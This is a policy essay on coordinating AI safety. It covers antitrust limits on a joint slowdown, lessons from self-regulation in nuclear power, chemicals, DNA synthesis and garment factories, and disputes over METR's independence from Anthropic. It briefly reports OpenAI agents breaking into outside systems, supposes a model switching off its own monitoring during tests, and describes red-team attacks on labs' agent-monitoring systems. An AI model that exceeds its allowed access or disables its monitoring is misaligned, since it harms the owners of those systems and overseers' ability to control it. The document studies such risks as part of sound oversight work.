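Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse very unlikely, but its authors' institute advised on the bill. Its stronger argument is that federal guidance cannot stop private lawsuits, and Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threats in 2015 because the 2014 statement had not removed enough doubt. That exemption expires on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

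The AI bill may not pass soon. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in July the Senate failed to begin debate on that bill. If Congress does not pass an exemption before the new Congress takes over in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

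### European and British law

An American exemption would not protect companies from competition authorities elsewhere. EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows them if they bring improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. UK law is similar. A safety agreement might meet these conditions more easily than it would pass the American test, though the companies would have to prove that it met them.

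Companies can break EU law by agreeing to limit technical development, even if they don't agree on prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas AI companies that slowed down together would be trying to make their products safer, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on technical progress.

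European enforcers have also taken a strict view of shared information in 2026. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission believes it can act against collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement. In February the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether hotel chains had shared information through a data company. Both concern prices, not AI safety, but a group that handles AI companies' confidential plans should take note.

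### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman would not wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the collaboration to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

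On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not need to claim that the safety worries are fake, and do not do so, because the engineers' case established that even real safety concerns don't justify an agreement to restrict competition.

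The claim has an obvious weakness, because publicly supporting the same idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But the case shows how hard it is to openly propose a joint slowdown without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

Antitrust officials have mostly opposed an exemption for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while asking for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered AI companies a meeting. His predecessor had warned the industry in April about unlawful collaboration, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

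Many antitrust lawyers agree with Woodward. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors.

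The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Lehane and Woodward were defending cooperation on safety in general. They are probably right that guidance would be enough for hazard warnings, research and tests. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to development. Guidance cannot protect those limits from private lawsuits, so the companies would need an exemption or a law that sets the limits for them. One of the Chamber's experts preferred such a law, arguing that the main developers lack the right incentives. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

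### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how the leading companies could gain. They lose money partly because each has to spend so much to keep up with the others. Suppose three companies each spend $50 billion a year on training. If they all agreed to spend $40 billion, each would save $10 billion without falling behind the others, while customers would wait longer for better models. The companies would save this money whether or not their models became safer.

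But a voluntary agreement between the leaders would also help competitors outside it. A company 12 months behind would be only six months behind if the leaders all waited six months. The leaders could prevent this only by getting the followers to wait too, or by persuading the government to make them.

That is why Ferguson objected to combining an exemption with regulation. A $20 million outside audit would add 0.05% to a $40 billion training budget, but 20% to a start-up's $100 million budget. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would leave the start-up free to catch up. The objection is therefore fair against rules that impose the same fixed costs on everyone, but much weaker against a temporary limit on the leaders. The leaders would still save money during the delay, which is a reason for the government to check that it lasts no longer than safety requires.

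### What a charity risks by bringing rivals together

The Sherman Act also applies to nonprofits. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of a leading manufacturer helped draft a letter to the society, a nonprofit standards body on which he also served. The society's reply suggested that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous, and the manufacturer used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

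An organisation can also face an antitrust case for passing information between competitors. Agri Stats collects data from meat companies and sells them reports on one another's business. The Justice Department and six states argued that this exchange itself harmed competition, and Agri Stats agreed to a settlement with them in 2026 (Danks, *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*). A charity that circulated AI companies' training schedules would take a similar risk, even if it sold no AI itself.

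If customers proved losses of $200 million, the court would award triple that, $600 million. The customers could try to collect all of it from any one defendant, which would have no right under federal law to make the others pay a share. Customers would normally pursue the companies, which have far more money than charities, and the September lawsuit names no charity, but legal fees alone could ruin a small nonprofit.

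A charity that only gives money to an open standards body faces little antitrust risk. A charity that runs the meetings should have an antitrust lawyer present, keep to a written agenda and stop any discussion of prices or release dates. It should let small companies take part and keep people from deciding questions about their competitors' products. Each company should then decide for itself what to do with the results.

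Inspection is harder to reconcile with competition law. A pacing agreement needs an outsider to catch companies that cheat, but cartels also police their members' limits on output. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to railway cartels, which wanted published prices so that members could not secretly undercut one another. An inspector can reduce the legal risk by checking each company against safety promises it made publicly and on its own. This would build some of the trust rivals need, but it would not bind them to a common limit.

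A charity can also pay for work on the law itself. Encode AI, a nonprofit that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, supports the Senate bill, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026). A private foundation cannot earmark a grant for lobbying, but it could pay lawyers to prepare a detailed plan for joint testing and help companies submit it to the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department publishes these letters, so a favourable one would also guide companies that had not taken part.

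## Has industry self-regulation reduced harm in other sectors?

Where competition law lets rivals write safety rules together, the rules help only if the companies follow them. Several dangerous industries have tried *self-regulation*, in which companies set and enforce their own rules without being legally required to. American nuclear plants became much safer after their owners began inspecting one another. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety programme seem to have had fewer accidents, but they did not pollute less. Companies that make synthetic DNA or buy clothing from Bangladesh have tried other versions.

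### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had only minor effects on health, but it frightened the public and the companies that ran nuclear plants. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they thought an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at a nuclear plant costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors would also have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the government regulator, says the owners in effect insure one another.

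The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its account, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), explains how the inspections worked at the time:

1. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit.
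2. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. They watched the staff at work and in simulated emergencies.
3. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant serious problems and triggered a shutdown.
4. Once a year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all the companies every plant's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

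The public never learns the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer can see them and charges well-rated plants less. The insurer also expects its customers to belong to INPO. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO can suspend a company that refuses to fix its problems, which would make insurance hard to get, but as of that report it had never needed to do so.

INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors began reporting serious problems in 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was unhappy with the owner's response and kept pressing. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, to close the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

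#### How much safer did the plants become?

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reports that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. Plants also produced 91% of their maximum output, up from 63%.

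These improvements made INPO cheap for its members. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Preventing one shutdown per reactor every ten years would roughly cover INPO's budget.

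INPO's contribution to the improvement is harder to estimate, because every plant belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. INPO executive Jeff Place gives the plants' own staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Still, INPO probably contributed a good deal. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the government's, and INPO clearly changed what happened at Peach Bottom.

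INPO did not prevent every serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of its reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay shutting down for the inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of being too lenient with some plants and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

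#### What happens if the regulator steps back?

In an earlier review, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. That may be changing. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an NRC proposal to cut its yearly inspection hours by 40%. Nieh has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

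The record may not justify this, since INPO achieved its results with the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. New companies are also less keen on INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later, and one argued that it was too early to commit to rules designed for large conventional plants.

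### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so the reputations of careful companies suffered too. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

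Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes told companies to reduce waste but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but by 2000 it never had.

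#### Did members pollute less?

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members in any one year.

A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. The weights came from the government's thresholds for reporting a spill. A chemical that companies must report after spilling one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. For each plant and year they then calculated

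relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't. This could be *adverse selection*, because a company with a bad record gains most from a respectable label. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 progress sped up only among companies outside the programme.

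The finding that members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain than the finding that the programme failed to speed up their improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during those years, so that comparison was based on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier relative to non-members.

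*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, so the study relied on factors that influenced joining but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner belonged to the association before the programme existed. It found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of ordinary progress.

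#### Accidents were different

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found a much better result for accidents. Its main method implies that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% on the same baseline. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

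Companies' own interests may explain why the programme did well on accidents and badly on pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, so companies had a reason to use what the programme taught them about preventing accidents. Most of the harm from routine emissions, however, falls on the neighbours.

#### Outside certification made little difference

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant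 effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

The most likely reason is that the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have one without polluting less. Members also hire the certifiers, and an experiment in India found that this arrangement made auditors less honest. The programme continues, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, that figure cannot show whether the programme helped.

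### DNA synthesis

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and a criminal might order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist drew attention to the problem by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to check each order and the customer's identity, and to keep records.

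The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. That is good coverage for a voluntary scheme, but a customer rejected by a member can try a company outside the consortium. Those companies save the cost of screening and can deliver faster. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA are another gap, unless the manufacturers build screening into them.

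Nobody routinely inspects how the consortium's members screen orders. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled orders that good screening should have stopped. There is no known attack using mail-order DNA from before or after the consortium formed in 2009, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence about whether it has reduced the risk.

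Charities have tried to fill some of these gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit whose biosecurity work Open Philanthropy had long funded, set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024. IBBIS develops common standards and gives away screening software, so even small companies can afford it. It also acts as a trusted go-between. When a team led by Microsoft found weaknesses in screening software in 2025, IBBIS took responsibility for deciding which researchers could see the sensitive details.

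IBBIS cannot make anyone use its software or standards. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. President Trump ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025, but the 90-day deadline passed without a revision. A charity can make a standard cheaper to follow, but the companies that most need to follow it may still see no reason to.

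### Clothing factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many Western clothing brands already paid for factory audits, and auditors had visited factories in the building. Within weeks, brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

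The Accord was a contract, which made it much stronger than an ordinary code of conduct:

- Independent engineers inspected every factory that supplied the brands, and the Accord published their reports.
- Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs.
- If a factory refused to make them, every brand had to stop buying from it.
- Unions had half the votes on the committee in charge. They could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts could enforce the result.

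The unions used that last power in 2016 against two brands, accusing them of not making suppliers do repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly to fix factories.

By 2021 the Accord's engineers had made about 38,000 inspections of some 1,600 factories and found more than 120,000 hazards. Factories had fixed over 90% of the problems from the first inspections, though most had missed their deadlines. Nearly 200 factories had lost their orders from the brands. The agreement covered only the dangers it named. Its inspections did not yet include boilers in 2017, when one exploded at an Accord factory and killed 13 people.

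There has been no comparable disaster since Rana Plaza, but repair figures are only indirect evidence of lives saved, and the Accord was not the only cause of the repairs. A rival group of mostly American brands, including Walmart and Gap, also reported fixing about 90% of the hazards in its factories, although it gave unions no comparable power over its members. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and cut off those that refused to make repairs. The threat of losing orders may therefore have mattered more than the unions' right to arbitration, at least while memories of the disaster were fresh.

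### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

| Sector | Who shares the loss from one accident? | Who inspects? | What can a careless company lose? | What legal force is behind the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | All plant owners | INPO staff and rivals' engineers | Its insurance | A regulator that can close plants |
| Chemicals | All companies, through their reputation | Nobody at first, then hired certifiers | Its membership | Ordinary pollution and safety laws |
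| DNA synthesis | Probably all companies, after an attack | Nobody routinely | Its membership | Little |
| Clothing | Brands, through their reputation | Independent engineers | Its orders | A contract that courts can enforce |

Nuclear power and clothing have the best results, and both combined real inspections with a penalty that a company could not ignore. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and each industry differs from AI in important ways.

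#### A shared loss

An accident at one AI company does some damage to the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, there were calls to slow down the whole industry. But Anthropic's share sale that autumn still succeeded, and an AI company can gain customers who no longer trust a rival. In 1979, by contrast, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they gained nothing from a distant plant's troubles.

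A law could make AI companies share the costs of accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. Suppose six companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing an accident that costs $30 billion. If each pays for its own accidents, it can expect to pay $300 million a year and has no direct financial interest in its rivals' safety. If all six split every cost equally, each can expect to pay $50 million a year for its own accidents and $250 million for the others'. Each then has a strong reason to inspect its rivals but less reason to be careful itself, so sharing costs would be dangerous without inspections and penalties.

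#### Inspection

The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor and method, so its outside audits are closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO. An audit that only checks whether a company has a safety team and a written policy would probably achieve as little as the chemical industry's certificates did. Auditors should instead test whether the safeguards work.

AI companies could not easily copy INPO's practice of borrowing engineers from rivals. The oil spill commission saw the same difficulty for drilling companies, which compete, use varied technology and worry about trade secrets and antitrust claims. It still thought they could have a similar institute, as long as the industry's lobbying organisation did not run it. Permanent inspectors with no job at a rival would be safer for AI, though they would need to be as skilled as the people they inspect. INPO attracts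 such skilled staff by matching industry pay.

#### Penalties

Neither the White House accord nor the Frontier Model Forum has a penalty comparable to losing insurance or orders. Insurers have less power over AI companies than over nuclear plants, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay.

Large customers may have more leverage. Banks, hospitals and governments could promise to buy only from AI developers that pass a common inspection, as the clothing brands did with factories. Suppliers of computing power could promise to sell only to developers that pass, but Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and would be slow to cut it off. A joint promise not to buy from a company would need careful legal advice, because competition law restricts boycotts.

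#### A regulator behind the rules

King and Lenox cite research on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by Joseph Rees, who called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could be polite to a badly run plant because both sides knew the government might intervene. The United States has no AI regulator with comparable inspectors and powers. Under California's SB 53, outsiders can check developers' published safety frameworks, but the law does not put government inspectors in developers' offices.

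The Accord shows that a contract can partly substitute for regulation. AI companies could sign one that lets an independent charity inspect them and take them to arbitration if they break their own safety promises. Such a contract would probably be less likely to violate competition law than a joint limit on development. Getting the companies to sign would be difficult, since the clothing brands signed the Accord only after more than 1,100 people had died.

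#### What would a charity pay for?

An AI inspection body would not need donations to cover its running costs. INPO's 2010 budget would come to $16.5 million each if split among the six companies in the White House accord. OpenAI is on track to burn through that much cash about every three hours in 2026. US tax law treats INPO as a charity because it relieves the government of work, even though its members fund it through compulsory dues.

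Charitable money would be more useful before such a body exists, when no company wants to pay to design inspections that might embarrass it. Donors could also fund free tools, as they have in DNA synthesis, so that smaller developers can meet the same standard. Donors would need to press for penalties for noncompliance from the beginning. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had no outside certification for its first 15 years, and adding it later made no measurable difference.

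## Can an evaluator be independent when its funders hold AI shares?

Chemical companies paid the firms that certified them. The testing nonprofit METR refuses such fees and relies on donations. In September 2026 critics argued that METR still isn't independent, because some of its donors' money comes from people who own Anthropic shares.

On the public evidence, those shares give METR little reason to go easy on Anthropic. Personal ties and Anthropic's power to end METR's access are more serious problems.

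### How a conflict can bend an honest judgement

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests to see whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, and the model does so in four of them. The evaluator has to decide whether to run more tests, whether the four cases were flukes, and whether to call the risk low or moderate. Experts could honestly disagree on each point, so a conflict of interest can affect the result without anyone lying. There are five main sources of conflict:

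- Payment by the company. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may give the company the benefit of the doubt on close calls. Even if every evaluator is unbiased, the company can hire the one whose methods find the fewest problems.
- Shares owned by a funder. The funder may never mention its shares, but the evaluator knows where next year's grant comes from. A funder who thinks well enough of a company to own part of it may also prefer evaluators who agree.
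- Hopes of a job. A researcher who might apply to an AI company next year would probably still report a serious fault, but might describe it more gently.
- Family and friendship. If a friend at the company says that a worrying result came from a broken test, the evaluator may check this less carefully than a stranger's explanation.
- Reliance on access. An evaluator that needs to see unreleased models may save its public criticism for the worst problems, so that the company lets it back in.

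Evaluators also face some pressure to find problems. Many of the donors who pay for evaluations are worried about AI, and an evaluator that never found anything wrong might have trouble raising money from them.

### The case against METR

In his essay of 12 September calling for a slowdown, Amodei gave METR as an example of the evaluators that should work inside every frontier company. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack author, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on X and asked Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views within days, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. His argument goes like this:

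1. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, put his shares into his foundation, Good Ventures.
2. The shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. They are now most of the foundation's portfolio.
3. Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, including the groups that fund METR.
4. METR therefore cannot afford to publish findings that would hurt Anthropic.
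5. The same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, through the Tarbell Center, which increases the demand for evaluators like METR.

Bass concluded that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. But it uses a significant amount of free *tokens*, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models.

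The ban on employees' donations seems fairly new. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up no more than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, correctly said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Moskovitz said they were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Berger's correction doesn't answer Bass's main point, because Coefficient still relies mostly on Moskovitz's money.

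The links in Bass's chain are not equally strong:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz gave Anthropic shares to a foundation | He says so, and Forbes reported it | Established |
| The foundation is Good Ventures | It fits his words, but the latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic and groups unlisted investments together | Likely |
| The shares were worth $7.7 billion | Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic | An upper limit |
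| Good Ventures helps to fund Coefficient | Both say so | Established |
| Coefficient's money reaches METR | It funded the charity that METR grew out of, and reportedly a later $10 million grant through another organisation. METR's list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient, but the list is incomplete | Likely, but indirect |
| Coefficient funds the Tarbell Center | Its records show $3.7 million, and Tarbell says Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 | Established |
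| METR softened its findings to protect the shares | None | Not shown |

The $7.7 billion comes from Anthropic's valuation in May 2026:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

The foundation may own less than 0.8%, particularly since Anthropic has kept issuing new shares.

Bass missed a more direct link between Anthropic shares and METR. METR also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, still owned Anthropic shares in November. Another supporter is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first funding round lists Eric Schmidt as an investor, though it is not public whether he has kept his shares.

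### Would METR notice a fall in Anthropic's share price?

Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion of assets. If the Anthropic shares came on top of that, they made up $7.7 billion of $17.8 billion at the May valuation, or about 43%, so Bass was probably wrong in September to call them a majority. At the November offer price, however, a full 0.8% stake would be worth about $11 billion, slightly more than half of the total.

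Moskovitz and his wife also have money outside the foundation. A March comparison by Transformer implies he was worth roughly $10 billion. With that included, Anthropic shares at the May valuation were about 28% of the money that might go to charity.

If METR published a report so damaging that Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, the foundation would lose up to $770 million, or 2.8% of the $27.8 billion total. If Coefficient had cut every grant by 2.8% in response, the $10 million that reportedly reached METR would have been $280,000 smaller. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It would risk losing far more than $280,000 of that if it hid a danger and was found out.

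The calculation assumes that a funder spreads its losses evenly. An angry funder could instead refuse to renew any of the $10 million, which is about a seventh of what METR raised in those six months. There is no evidence that Coefficient has threatened any grantee this way, but a grantee might worry about losing its funding even without a threat.

Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, depends on Coefficient much more directly. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In that case the shares would create a temptation to be too harsh, since a critical report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, its competitor. The concern about funders' shares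 therefore covers excessive severity toward rivals as well as leniency toward Anthropic.

METR's published work gives some evidence of whether it favours one AI company over another. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Another, working with Redwood, did the same at OpenAI in October. Each found new vulnerabilities, and METR published summaries of both exercises.

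METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how far AI could automate their research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR dropped the complaint about presentation in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of corrections that Anthropic planned to make. It still thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

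An evaluator on Anthropic's payroll would probably not have reported the miscounted survey, as METR did. But it is easier to see whether METR reports an error like this than whether its overall judgement of the risk is too generous, and that judgement matters more.

The Next Web argues more convincingly that the whole field is financially exposed to a crash in AI shares. Because so much future giving depends on those shares, a crash would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the companies came under pressure to cut corners. This would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest.

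### Gyges's objections

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a separate case that is only partly about money, and finds Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors absurd for four reasons.

METR's staff are too close to the people they would judge. METR has disclosed that some of them have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) adds that METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

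METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a few of METR's employees evaluate models.

Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, even though METR would never sell them. Gyges also traces METR's $10 million grant from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, back to Coefficient. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits there is no proof.

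Finally, Anthropic can simply tell METR to leave. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who has legal powers and works for the government.

The last objection is the strongest. The social ties are also real, but they are hard to avoid because few people know how to test a frontier model and most of them have worked together. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little relative to METR's budget, and the firm could check compliance with METR's existing conflict policy.

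### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic answered some of these criticisms a month later. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. The METR employees cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

METR's publication rights are stronger than many people expected. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about Anthropic's risks, accidents or practices. It can require METR to remove details in a few narrow categories, but METR can then say publicly that Anthropic removed too much, as long as it doesn't reveal the details.

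Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it needs for one narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve |
| 2 | More internal information | The evaluator, after redactions it can publicly dispute |
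| 3 | About what an employee sees | Much the same as level 2 |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, which is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first. A favourable report from the first level deserves less weight because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what Anthropic requires of its evaluators: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. An independent evaluator must own no Anthropic shares and must not depend on the company for money or operations. As Clubic describes it, the rule covers the evaluator's own shares, not its funders'. METR has separated its team inside Anthropic from its other researchers, who cannot see the team's work even if they collaborate with Anthropic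 on something else.

The rules do much to prevent censorship, but they don't give METR a right to continued access. Protos reported in September that Anthropic's agreement with METR was for eight weeks. An evaluator that has to renew its access every two months has a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels. Public embarrassment is the main thing that would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a critical report.

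### The contract with Accenture

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, unlike the consulting company Accenture. On 18 September Anthropic announced that evaluators led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would attack its models to find weaknesses, test its safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each, which is more than METR raised in its record six months.

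Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture's staff rely on that tool, it would be awkward for the firm to report that Anthropic is careless about safety.

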